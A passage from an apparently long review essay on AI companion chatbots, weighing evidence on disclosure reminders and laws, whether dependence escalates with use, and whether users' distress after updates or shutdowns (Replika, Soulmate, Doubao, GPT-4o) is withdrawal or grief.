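They also argue that reminders could backfire, because people who remember that the chatbot is artificial may be more inclined to share intimate details, which lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). Someone ashamed of a debt, for instance, may find it easier to tell a machine than a person. Sharing more could also strengthen attachment. Deliberate disclosure was associated with attachment in the survey by Hwang and colleagues, although attachment may instead lead users to confide more.

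The most serious concern is that reminders could distress users. A lonely man who has just told his companion about his wife's death may not want a message pointing out that nobody is there. He would have to cope with both the loss and the thought that he is fundamentally separate from the only one he can tell. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that isolated users are the most at risk and that the effect may depend on what the conversation is about. They want researchers to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them. According to MSUToday (2026), they also call for research on how to word reminders and how reminders affect emotional dependence.

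These arguments are plausible, but they don't show how often reminders do harm or whether the harm outweighs any benefit. A message that briefly upsets some users might still prevent others from drifting into a relationship they would later regret.

Banks and Li go further and suggest that it may be better to leave users with an open mind about what the AI is. Their experiment offers little support for this. People who read that Jackie had no mind saw less potential for a bond than people who read that it had one. If the denial caused this difference, telling newcomers that a companion has no mind may make them less likely to become attached, which is roughly what supporters of reminders hope for. The experiment contains no evidence about people who already love a companion, whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

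Information about a chatbot may have a limited effect once people have got to know it. Most people who had chatted with a chatbot called Day still found it responsive after seeing its hidden instructions, which reveal far more than any reminder. But few of them had felt close to it, so people with a strong bond might react differently.

### Laws that require reminders

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. As enacted, it requires operators to remind users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

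California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires less for adults. As enacted, it says operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. By default, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to tell users clearly that they are interacting with AI, and to remind them, for example in a pop-up window, when they first use the service, log in again or show signs of excessive dependence. Providers would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

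These notices correct the belief that a companion is human, which few attached users seem to hold. None of them says that the AI has no feelings, although some attached users believe it does. A woman who thinks her companion is a new kind of being with its own emotions could agree with every reminder and carry on as before.

The timing of reminders also limits what the rules can do. Participants who chatted with Day spent about 23 minutes on it per session, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have reached them. New York's daily notice would reach such users, but people may soon stop reading a message they see every day. The Chinese draft would direct reminders at users who seem dependent. These users may need help the most, but if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, they are also the most likely to be hurt by a badly timed message.

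Researchers could test this by randomly assigning attached users to different messages. One group might read that the companion is not human, another that it has no feelings, and a third might get only a suggestion to take a break. The researchers would have to measure perceived mind as well as attachment and distress, because if attachment didn't change, belief might be unimportant or the message might have failed to change what people believed. But if users came to see much less feeling in their companion and remained just as attached, that would be good evidence that people don't need to believe in an AI's feelings to stay attached to it.

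## Do salience and tolerance grow with continued use?

Tolerance implies an increase over time. Someone who rates their urge for more time with a companion at 5 out of 7 may have given the same answer for two years, or may have started at 2 and climbed. Only the second pattern shows escalation, and researchers can't distinguish the two with a single survey. Salience can be high without rising, but people who worry about AI companions usually fear that preoccupation grows. To test for either kind of increase, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly.

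Reddit posts are poor evidence of whether tolerance grows with continued use. Agarwal and colleagues defined tolerance as "escalating usage over time", but they used a language model to label it from single exchanges. At best, such a label shows that users felt their use had grown.

### Four weeks with a plain chatbot

After surveying Replika and Character.ai users, Hwang and colleagues invited 139 participants whose chat records covered more than a month to try a new chatbot. Of these, 110 took part in the first week and 84 completed the fourth. They talked to the chatbot once a week, earning $6.50 each time, and then answered the same questions they had answered about their own companion.

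The chatbot, called Study Bot, ran on GPT-4.1 in an ordinary chat window. It was instructed to act as an AI companion, to listen and respond, and to keep each reply under 150 words. It had no avatar or life story, but it received the text of earlier sessions, so it could refer back to them.

The table shows the average scores, from 1 to 7. The first column covers all 303 people in the original survey, not only those who tried Study Bot.

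| Score | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Tolerance | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Withdrawal | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Agency | 4.73 | 4.63 | 4.32 | 4.51 | 4.57 |

None of these scores escalated. Salience fell in the second week and then returned to its starting level. Tolerance also fell but recovered very little, ending a quarter of a point below its first value. Withdrawal hardly changed. A dip followed by a recovery might mean that people got bored with the chatbot and then settled into a routine, but it doesn't mean that they needed more and more of it.

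Even the recovery may be partly due to dropout, because people who were less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave, which raises the average of those who remain. Dropout probably doesn't explain all of it. The group shrank by 11 people between the second week and the fourth. If nobody else's salience had changed, those 11 would need to have averaged about 1.1 in the second week, almost the lowest possible score. Dropout is a less likely explanation for the fall in the second week, since 15 people had just left and their leaving would tend to raise the average.

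In the first week, after one conversation with Study Bot, participants rated its salience as highly as the survey's users had rated that of their own companions. A chatbot they had used only once could hardly have taken up much of their time or thoughts, so their answers probably reflected their existing habits. For each additional point of salience that people reported for their own companion, they reported about 0.73 points more for Study Bot, and this association was just as strong at the end of the month as at the beginning. It was similar for tolerance and somewhat weaker for withdrawal (0.55).

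The study is a poor test of how dependence begins because the participants already had a companion, and many seem to have judged the new chatbot, Study Bot, against it. They also talked to Study Bot on a fixed schedule, so they could not show tolerance by using it more.

### Agency from week to week

Perceived agency continued to predict all five outcomes through parasocial interaction and engagement. For withdrawal, the standardised coefficients for this chain were 0.325, 0.407, 0.430 and 0.298 across the four weeks. They ranged from 0.405 to 0.505 for salience and from 0.334 to 0.451 for tolerance. All these coefficients are larger than the survey's, which ranged from 0.246 to 0.274, although Hwang and colleagues describe the pattern as weaker than with people's own companions.

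One possible reason is that participants disagreed more about Study Bot than about companions they had chosen. The standard deviation of agency ratings rose from 1.32 in the survey to 1.64 in the second week. People who find a chatbot dull may rate it low on everything, and enthusiasts may rate it high on everything. This alone would strengthen the associations.

Perceived agency remained a significant predictor throughout the four weeks, but perceived anthropomorphism and intelligence did not. This suggests that agency matters more than human-likeness, though with about 100 people instead of 303, a weak association can easily lose significance by chance.

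The weekly coefficients also can't show that agency makes tolerance grow, because each one compares different people in the same week. To get evidence of that, the researchers would need to test whether people reported more tolerance the week after they saw more agency in Study Bot than they usually did.

### Did the plain chatbot catch up with people's own companions?

Hwang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same data. They report that responses to Study Bot began in the third week to converge with responses to people's own companions, and that 16 of the 22 scores converged within the study. In their view, people can develop the kind of companionship they want from their own AI in as few as four conversations.

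To reach this conclusion, they subtracted each person's rating of their own companion from their rating of Study Bot and fitted a curve to the differences. For salience, the curve is

difference = 1.226 − 0.987t + 0.143t²

where t stands for time. The curve reaches its lowest point at t = 3.45 and returns to zero, where the two ratings would be equal, at t = 5.28. It is tempting to read these values as weeks, but the curve reproduces the differences the paper reports for each week only if the first week counts as t = 2. The gap was therefore widest between the second and third weeks, and would close at about week 4.3. The same correction puts the closing point for tolerance at about week 5.2. Both are after the last session, so they are forecasts rather than observations.

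The forecasts are also unreliable because a curve of this shape must keep rising once it turns upwards. By the eighth week, it would put Study Bot's salience almost four points above that of people's own companions. The average score would be nearly 8, which is above the scale's maximum of 7.

The label "converged" also covers different patterns. For salience, ratings of Study Bot were 0.13 points from ratings of people's own companions in the first week, moved to 0.40 points away in the second and were back to 0.10 in the fourth. For tolerance, the gap was still 0.39 points and statistically significant in the last week, although the researchers count it as having converged. For withdrawal, they found no convergence. People expected to be less troubled by losing Study Bot than by losing their own companion, and the gap stayed between 0.64 and 0.73 points across all four conversations.

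### Attachment without growing dependence

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) had a comparison group, unlike the study of Study Bot. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters, such as stress or a difficult relationship, for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks in the summer of 2024. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. The two groups were similar in gender, mental health and previous use of AI.

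Attachment rose in the active group. Participants rated how attached they felt to their assigned AI on a five-point scale, and 45 of the 89 gave a higher rating at the end than at the start. Ratings rose by 61% in this group and by 28% in the other. The difference of 33 percentage points is significant but very uncertain, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64. Some of the difference may be due to familiarity, because the active group rated a system they had just been given, while the others rated whatever AI they had in mind, which they may have known for a long time.

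People also meant different things by "attached". Of the 45 whose rating rose, 21 denied having become emotionally attached to the AI. They mentioned its unnatural style, its limited emotional intelligence and the lack of shared experiences. Perhaps they had grown attached to it as a useful object, like a notebook, or had just come to rely on it. A rising score on a one-item measure of attachment therefore doesn't show that an emotional bond is growing, let alone one in Bowlby's sense.

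Dependence didn't rise with attachment. Chandra and colleagues measured five signs of dependence: over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. The total rose by about 9% in the active group and 10% in the comparison group. Withdrawal did rise significantly in the active group, by 18%, but it also rose by 16% in the comparison group, so the increase can't be attributed to the daily conversations. Scores were also near the bottom of the scale, so the 18% rise was only about a fifth of a point.

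One warning sign was that, among active participants, withdrawal rose about half a point more on a four-point scale in those who had already used AI often than in those who had used it rarely. Yet the frequent users also became less attached than the others. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this may be a chance result. If it holds up, it would mean attachment and withdrawal can move in opposite directions.

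### One year later

Five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), researchers questioned 114 of the same people again in August 2025. Their average dependence score, on a scale from 5 to 20, was 6.01 before the experiment, 6.33 just after it and 6.87 at the follow-up. This may be gradual growth, but it was slow. Over fourteen months, the average score rose by about one step on one of the five questions.

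The score rose for excessive use and over-reliance, which could equally reflect people using AI more for work. After a year, participants from the active group were no more dependent than the others, so the month of emotional conversations doesn't seem to have led to growing dependence. But those who answered the follow-up were older, less impulsive and less likely to have reported a mental health condition than those who didn't, so the people most likely to develop problems may have been missing.

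Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use, which includes preoccupation, trouble controlling use and interference with sleep. The average score was only 1.62 out of 5, and seven people scored above the midpoint. Participants who had looked to AI for company or escape a year earlier scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't. This fits the view that users' own needs matter. However, the researchers measured problematic use only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's score had risen.

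### Heavy use and growing use

If tolerance develops, people should spend more and more time with a chatbot when they are free to do so. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that could check this from usage records. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They were also assigned to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

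Average use stayed at about 5.3 minutes a day throughout the month. But participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day, so most were probably doing little more than the study required. Individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Flat average use is evidence against rapid escalation in ordinary users, but a few people could have increased their use without changing the average much.

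After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a five-point scale, and problematic use was also close to its minimum. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month with higher scores on both, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The abstract reports this as a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show whether more time made them dependent or becoming dependent led them to talk longer. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

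Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text and to have different types of conversation. At the same amount of daily use, people assigned to either voice were less dependent than those assigned to text, although this advantage shrank among heavier users. Personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones. In the British trial, by contrast, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy. The trials used different comparison topics and measures, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be premature to assume that personal conversation always increases dependence.

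Longer-term data come from people who had chosen to use an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at first still tended to do so, and they were more likely to use it for companionship and to confide in it. The paper describes these links as "reinforcing dynamics". But the link between early and later use shows only that the heavier users tended to remain heavier users than the others, which could happen whether everyone's use rose, fell or stayed the same.

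On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with a statement about feeling out of touch without the chatbots fell from 3.54 to 2.72, and average daily time also fell. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. These figures don't show that the typical user cut down, because the first averages include everyone who took the original survey and the heaviest users were less likely to return. Still, the results from Zhang and colleagues show no sign of a general escalation.

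Interviews suggest that average scores may hide opposite changes among users. In *Intimate Strangers by Design*, one participant created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, began to talk to her about other things and eventually called her a friend. Another came to treat the companion like a small zoo in the computer, to check on now and then. A third no longer needed theirs. If tolerance scores rose by two points for one user in ten and fell by 0.3 for the other nine, the average would fall slightly, and researchers who looked only at the average would miss the people they were worried about.

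### Mitsuku and Replika

Two older studies had conflicting results. In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 118 people got to know Mitsuku, a chatbot made for social conversation. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants had seven five-minute conversations over three weeks, and as the weeks went by they found Mitsuku less socially attractive and told it less about themselves.

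A year later, Marita Skjuve and colleagues reported on 28 new Replika users they had followed for 12 weeks. The users' relationships with Replika formed gradually, much as human friendships do, and *The User-In-Context Framework* describes these relationships as deepening in trust and self-disclosure.

The most obvious difference is that Croes and Antheunis assigned Mitsuku to their participants, while Skjuve and colleagues studied people who had installed Replika themselves, some of them up to eight weeks before the study began. Anyone who found Replika tedious in the first few days would probably have left before the researchers could recruit them. The Mitsuku participants also spent only 35 minutes in total with the chatbot, which is enough time for the novelty to wear off but little time to form a friendship.

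The products may also have mattered. Replika is designed to build a relationship, and *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites an earlier month-long study by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard in which deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted a computer agent and whether they wanted to continue with it. Better memory is a less convincing explanation, because the 12 Replika users interviewed for *Beyond Human Bonds* (Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues, 2026) noticed its memory problems but did not find that they held the relationship back much.

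Some later findings fit the idea that people's closeness to a chatbot depends on whether they chose it. Ratings of Study Bot, which researchers assigned to participants, dipped after the first week, and few participants in the randomised trial with Replika kept using it afterwards. But attachment rose among the people whom Chandra and colleagues assigned to a chatbot, so closeness doesn't always fade when someone else makes the choice. The new Replika users confided more as they came to know and trust the chatbot, as people do with a new friend. This doesn't show tolerance, which would mean that each conversation had less effect than before.

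### How researchers could detect tolerance

Tolerance means using more because the old amount has lost its effect, so a study has to measure both the amount of use and its effect. Someone who uses the companion less as its effect weakens is probably just bored, and someone who uses it more while its effect stays the same may simply enjoy it.

The British trial found slight evidence that the chatbot's effect weakened with use. Conversations improved participants' mood less as the month went on, and participants liked the chatbot less even as they grew sadder about parting from it. But sessions lasted five to ten minutes, so the trial couldn't show whether participants would have talked for longer to regain the original effect.

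A better study would recruit people before they first open a companion app, let them use it as much as they like, and automatically record how long they use it. Occasionally, the app would randomly assign them a conversation of ten, twenty or forty minutes and ask about their mood before and after. If ten minutes reliably calmed a user in the first month but it took forty by the sixth, and the user's chosen sessions had also become longer, that would be good evidence of tolerance.

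The researchers would still have to rule out increased stress in the user's life, which may also make someone need longer conversations. They could ask a random selection of users to take two weeks off. Ten minutes of conversation should help more after the break if repeated use had weakened the companion's effect, but about as much as before if the user's troubles had grown. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who quit the app, and to analyse each person's trend separately, because a flat average could hide a small group whose use was escalating.

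## When the AI changes or is taken away, is the distress withdrawal or grief?

Most withdrawal scores come from people who still have their companion and are imagining life without it. Real losses are better evidence, and there have been several since 2023. Replika removed erotic roleplay, the Soulmate app closed, and OpenAI replaced and later retired GPT-4o. Each time, some users were very upset, but it is less clear what upset them.

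### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a man has talked every night for a year to a companion named Mira, and then the company closes the app. He sleeps badly, is irritable and keeps reaching for his phone. This could be withdrawal, because he has lost an activity that used to calm him. He could also be grieving for Mira in particular. We would expect different things to happen next under each explanation.

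| Event | If he is in withdrawal | If he is grieving |
|---|---|---|
| He gets a different chatbot that is just as engaging | He feels better | He still misses Mira |
| Mira stays available but her personality changes, and the conversations are as enjoyable as before | He hardly minds | He feels that he has lost her |
| He uses no chatbot for several weeks | The restlessness and the urge to chat fade | He may lose the urge to chat but still miss Mira |
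| The original Mira comes back | He feels better | He feels better |

Relief when the companion returns therefore can't distinguish withdrawal from grief. Whether the distress fades with time is not a very clear test either, since grief also tends to ease. A substitute chatbot is a better test, but only if it is as engaging as the original. If it is cold, the man might still be in withdrawal, like a smoker who has switched to weak cigarettes. He must also see the substitute as someone other than Mira. If he copies her memories into another app and regards the result as Mira, he has kept his partner, so his relief would fit both explanations.

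### Replika's change of personality

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. Replika then removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

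De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share grew from roughly 25% to 38%, with no similar rise at the same time in 2022. Boles describes a newer study by De Freitas's team that puts the increase at 13% to 38%, so the size of the increase depends a good deal on how researchers select and classify posts.

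For the 2024 paper, researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. The writer clearly expressed sadness in 65 of them, and in 40 linked it to having lost their Replika altogether. Many other users were simply dissatisfied customers. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, while posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63.

The sad posts sound like grief, but the update also took away erotic roleplay, which some users had become used to, so withdrawal could explain part of the reaction. Some users of the free version also complained that their Replika's personality had changed. They can't have been missing erotic roleplay, because it was a subscription feature they never had.

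A survey of users shortly after the update is also consistent with grief. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is only a correlation, and users who were already distraught may have been more likely to say their companion's identity had changed.

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments to test whether such changes cause distress, asking users of AI companions to imagine an update. In one experiment with 320 users, those who imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected them scored 50.6 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8.5 for those who imagined no change. The option to go back to the old version reduced the score to 39.0, which would be expected whether the distress was withdrawal or grief.

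Another experiment, with 302 users, separates the two explanations better. One group imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. Another imagined that it could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Companion seems to have lost its identity (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
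| Better at language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| In love with hundreds of others | 57.2 | 40.0 |

The update that made the companion love hundreds of other people didn't take any activity away from the user, and participants agreed that it had made the companion more capable. Withdrawal can't easily explain why they would be upset, but the loss of a special relationship can. Loss of identity alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause much mourning. An update that improved the companion's language skills made it seem 27 points less like its old self, but increased mourning by less than 8 points.

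Participants in these experiments only imagined the loss, which is also a weakness of the usual withdrawal questions. The experiments also measured mourning but not restlessness or the urge to chat, so they could not have detected withdrawal.

It isn't clear how literally people take the word "mourn" either. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. The average mourning score was 64.0 for Replika and 74.8 for a pet, but still 46.6 for a favourite brand, which few people would grieve for in the ordinary sense. The comparison with a favourite app is more convincing. Users expected to be about equally disappointed to lose the app and their Replika, but to mourn their Replika more, which suggests that they would miss more than a good service.

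### When a companion shuts down for good

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. Banks (2024) studied 58 of its users in *Deletion, Departure, Death* and found that most experienced the loss as a death, metaphorical or literal. The Syracuse University iSchool reports that a few were just disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Most coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform.

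Saving a persona fits grief better than withdrawal, because it takes extra effort and any engaging chatbot should relieve withdrawal. But users who make that effort aren't necessarily grieving. They may rebuild a familiar persona because it reliably soothes them, just as someone who moves abroad might look for their usual brand of tea.

Users' beliefs about the nature of their companion also influenced how they coped. In Banks's study, as summarised by Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to the Soulmate app grieved its loss as a permanent death.

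After a more recent shutdown, users posted more about keeping or restoring the same companion than about replacing it with another chatbot. On 4 July 2026, users of the Chinese AI service Doubao learned that it would end its user-built agents on 15 July. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, collected posts about the shutdown from the social network Weibo and followed 114 accounts that posted both before and after it. Of the 1,779 posts these accounts made after the shutdown, 290 were about saving records, 199 about moving an agent elsewhere, 45 about rebuilding one and only 16 about using another service as a substitute.

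Accounts that had used more relationship language before the shutdown, such as expressions of intimacy or farewell, posted more about rebuilding an agent afterwards. For each additional 10 percentage points of such language, the odds that a later post would be about rebuilding were about 50% higher, even after the researchers accounted for how often the account had already discussed rebuilding. The odds that a later post would be about finding a substitute were also 27% higher, but this result was based on very few posts and disappeared when the researchers excluded accounts with only one post in either period.

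The results suggest that people who described a relationship wanted that particular agent back. But the search terms included words for saving and moving agents, which probably inflated those counts. People who had happily switched to another chatbot also had little reason to post about it. Because the researchers coded what people wrote, including reposts and news reports, the study doesn't show whether a rebuilt agent made anyone feel better.

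Sixth Tone describes a woman named Chen whose Doubao agent was modelled on her former partner. After the shutdown, she moved its data to another app and paid for a new version on a third platform, but "it never felt the same". Her case fits grief, unless the new agents were less soothing for some other reason.

### The two losses of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users protested. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, and did so on 13 February. These losses come closer than Replika's update to testing whether another chatbot can replace the lost one, because users could immediately talk to another fluent chatbot in the same app.

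Many users didn't accept the new model as a replacement. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, and it labelled 22,879 as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table shows these reasons, and a post could count towards two of them.

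| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support or a shared history | 11% |

Posts about a continuing relationship or a shared history fit grief. Withdrawal could explain some complaints about style and the lack of an alternative, if the new model was less satisfying to talk to. But many complaints don't require either explanation. For example, a novelist who has spent a year learning to get good dialogue out of one model has a practical reason to object when it disappears.

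Lai's study of the first removal found a similar mixture. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed a relationship with the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some posts doing both. Some users mourned a particular companion. One wrote "I lost Solace today" after losing access to GPT-4o.

The share of posts about attachment varies widely between studies. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 38% of English posts and 78% of Japanese ones. Researchers define attachment differently. Also, Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few frequent writers may have had a large influence.

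In the newer study that Boles describes, De Freitas's team examined Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the switch to GPT-5. The share of negative posts in ChatGPT communities rose from 20% to 33%, a smaller increase than after Replika's update. Users of both products said their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health. Nobody assessed the writers, so a mention of depression doesn't show that the writer was depressed.

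The withdrawal explanation could still hold if GPT-5 was a poor substitute, since it was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares generations of GPT models and, as its title suggests, disputes that the newer ones were less empathetic. If the new models were equally empathetic and people were still upset, grief becomes more plausible. The paper interprets the protests as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgment that the model had lost abilities. That is too simple, given how many users complained about effects on their work, the quality of the replies or their rights.

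Even a warmer model might not have satisfied everyone. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* reports that OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but that some users with AI companions were still mourning.

### Human-like companions and grief

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked more closely at how users' perceptions relate to their reactions. They read about 800 posts on "discontinuation" from five Reddit communities for AI companions and chatbots. Their term includes updates, shutdowns, bans and users' own decisions to leave.

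They classified anthropomorphism as strong if the writer used "he" or "she", gave the AI a personal name or described it as a partner or friend. They counted it as mild if the writer treated the AI mainly as a tool. The table summarises their seven patterns.

| What the user thinks happened | Anthropomorphism | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The platform trapped or altered the companion, which could still be rescued | Strong | Intense |
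| The companion changed or died for good | Strong | Intense |
| There was a technical fault | Mild | Moderate |
| The platform forced the companion to break up with the user | Strong | Intense |
| The companion chose to break up | Strong | Moderate to intense |
| The user ended a close relationship | Strong | Intense |
| The user stopped using a service | Mild | Mild |

Users who described the AI as a partner wrote about heartbreak and grief. Those who described it as a tool complained about the service, with remarks such as "that is annoying to me", and rarely regarded the loss as permanent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that this is because "tools are replaceable, while persons are not". The contrast fits grief, which requires the loss of someone irreplaceable. It also means that the distress depends partly on how users perceive the AI, since an update that annoys one person can feel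 like a death to another.

However, the researchers judged both anthropomorphism and emotion from the same posts. A heartbroken user will probably write "I lost him" even if she normally calls her companion "it", so grief may have made users describe their companions as more human. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask users how they see their companion before it changes or is taken away.

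How human the companion seems matters, and so do users' views about its identity. Many in the study saw their companion as separate from the model that ran it, and they saved chat logs and descriptions of its personality to carry its "essence" to another platform. Others thought the model was part of who the companion was. One user had an "AI family" in GPT-4o and realised that GPT-5 would have the family's memories but wouldn't be the same beings.

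Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people who thought the change was reversible kept trying to undo it, whereas those who thought it was final were more likely to look back and accept it. But their summary of the patterns lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response to every pattern, including permanent death and the user's own decision to leave. The link between believing a change is reversible and repeatedly trying to repair it is plausible, but the study doesn't firmly establish it.

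The posts also can't show how common any of these reactions are. People who shrug off an update seldom write about it, and most members of these communities had chosen to discuss AI companions. The researchers looked for posts that would test their categories, so the 800 are not a random sample even of the communities' posts. A language model selected 86,551 posts as candidates, but the researchers' reading of 500 random posts suggested that only about 10% of the full collection, or about 31,000 posts, were relevant.

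### The proposal of "AI discontinuation effects"

In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) propose a name for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when an AI mental health tool suddenly ends or gets worse. They distinguish these effects from withdrawal and attribute them to losing what felt like a supportive relationship, particularly if the user saw the AI as human-like. The name also covers reactions to "zombie AI", in which the tool still runs but its personality or responsiveness has changed.

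They usefully distinguish three reactions. Grief is the response to losing an AI the user had bonded with, dependency is reliance on it for support or daily coping, and addiction-like use involves preoccupation, loss of control and distress when cutting down. One person could have all three. For example, a user who loses a chatbot might miss its personality, have no other way to calm down at night and feel a strong urge to open the app.

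The evidence that discontinuation effects are a distinct phenomenon is thin. Kelly and colleagues cite research on Woebot, a scripted chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, in which some users' depressive symptoms returned after the service abruptly ended. They accept that the symptoms may have returned because the benefits didn't last or because users had lost a source of support. Symptoms can return when a treatment ends, so their return doesn't show that users were in withdrawal or grieving for the chatbot.

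The rest of their argument relies mostly on analogies. People with gaming disorder can become irritable and anxious when they stop playing, which supports interpreting the distress as withdrawal. Clients in human therapy feel better prepared when they agree to the ending than when the counsellor imposes it, which is closer to grief. The Reddit users who chose to leave their companion also seemed to find closure more easily. But they may have chosen to leave because they were ready to, so the choice itself may not have helped.

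The definition also makes the proposal hard to test. If discontinuation effects come from the loss of a relationship by definition, a clinician has to know that a patient is grieving before using the term. Distress after a shutdown can't confirm grief, because withdrawal could look the same. The proposal is more useful as a reason to plan how people stop using a companion, since advance notice and a gradual reduction in use could help them whichever explanation is right.

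### When people go without a chatbot

The most direct way to detect withdrawal would be to have regular users give up chatbots for a few weeks and record how they feel each day. None of the studies of real losses described above did this. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and related risks. These studies used interviews, ethnography, surveys and online posts. Their reports of withdrawal-like reactions came largely from researchers coding what users wrote, without standardised clinical scales.

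The review reports that some users avoided every chatbot after a system failure, which counts against withdrawal as the only explanation. The original researchers called this "transferable withdrawal", but they meant withdrawing from chatbots, which is almost the opposite of craving one. Someone who mainly needed to chat would probably look for another app. Avoiding them all looks more like the reaction of someone who has been hurt and doesn't want to risk it again.

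Participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues reported sadness at a real ending. Such sadness doesn't necessarily show withdrawal either, because it could be grief for that particular chatbot.

An experiment could assign regular users to keep their companion, switch to an equally warm chatbot with no memory of them, or use no chatbot. If people who switched soon felt as well as those who kept their companion, while people with no chatbot were restless for a week or two, that would favour withdrawal. Grief would be the better explanation if people who switched missed their old companion about as much as people with no chatbot did. Researchers would have to leave out anyone at risk of serious harm, so the results might not apply to the most dependent users.

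For now, the closest evidence on abstinence comes from people who quit on their own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who spent more and more time in a fantasy world where he was a prince protected by a female knight. He thought about it constantly, uninstalled the app and then felt "empty". His preoccupation resembles addiction, but he also missed a particular character, so his emptiness could be withdrawal, grief or both.

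Another user set strict rules for quitting, including "no looking for a replacement character". This rule suggests that a new character would have been tempting, which fits withdrawal better than grief. A third user kept rebuilding a lost companion from old conversations, but the companion always seemed to "die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Grief for one companion may have been driving this compulsive behaviour.

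Semafor describes Abbey, a woman who considers herself married to Lucian, a companion based on ChatGPT. With a therapist's help, she is trying to reduce her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. If she feels restless during the hours she has given up, the cause is unlikely to be grief, because she still talks to Lucian every day. Grief would be a more likely explanation than withdrawal if an update changed his personality and she were heartbroken while still talking to him for eight hours a day.
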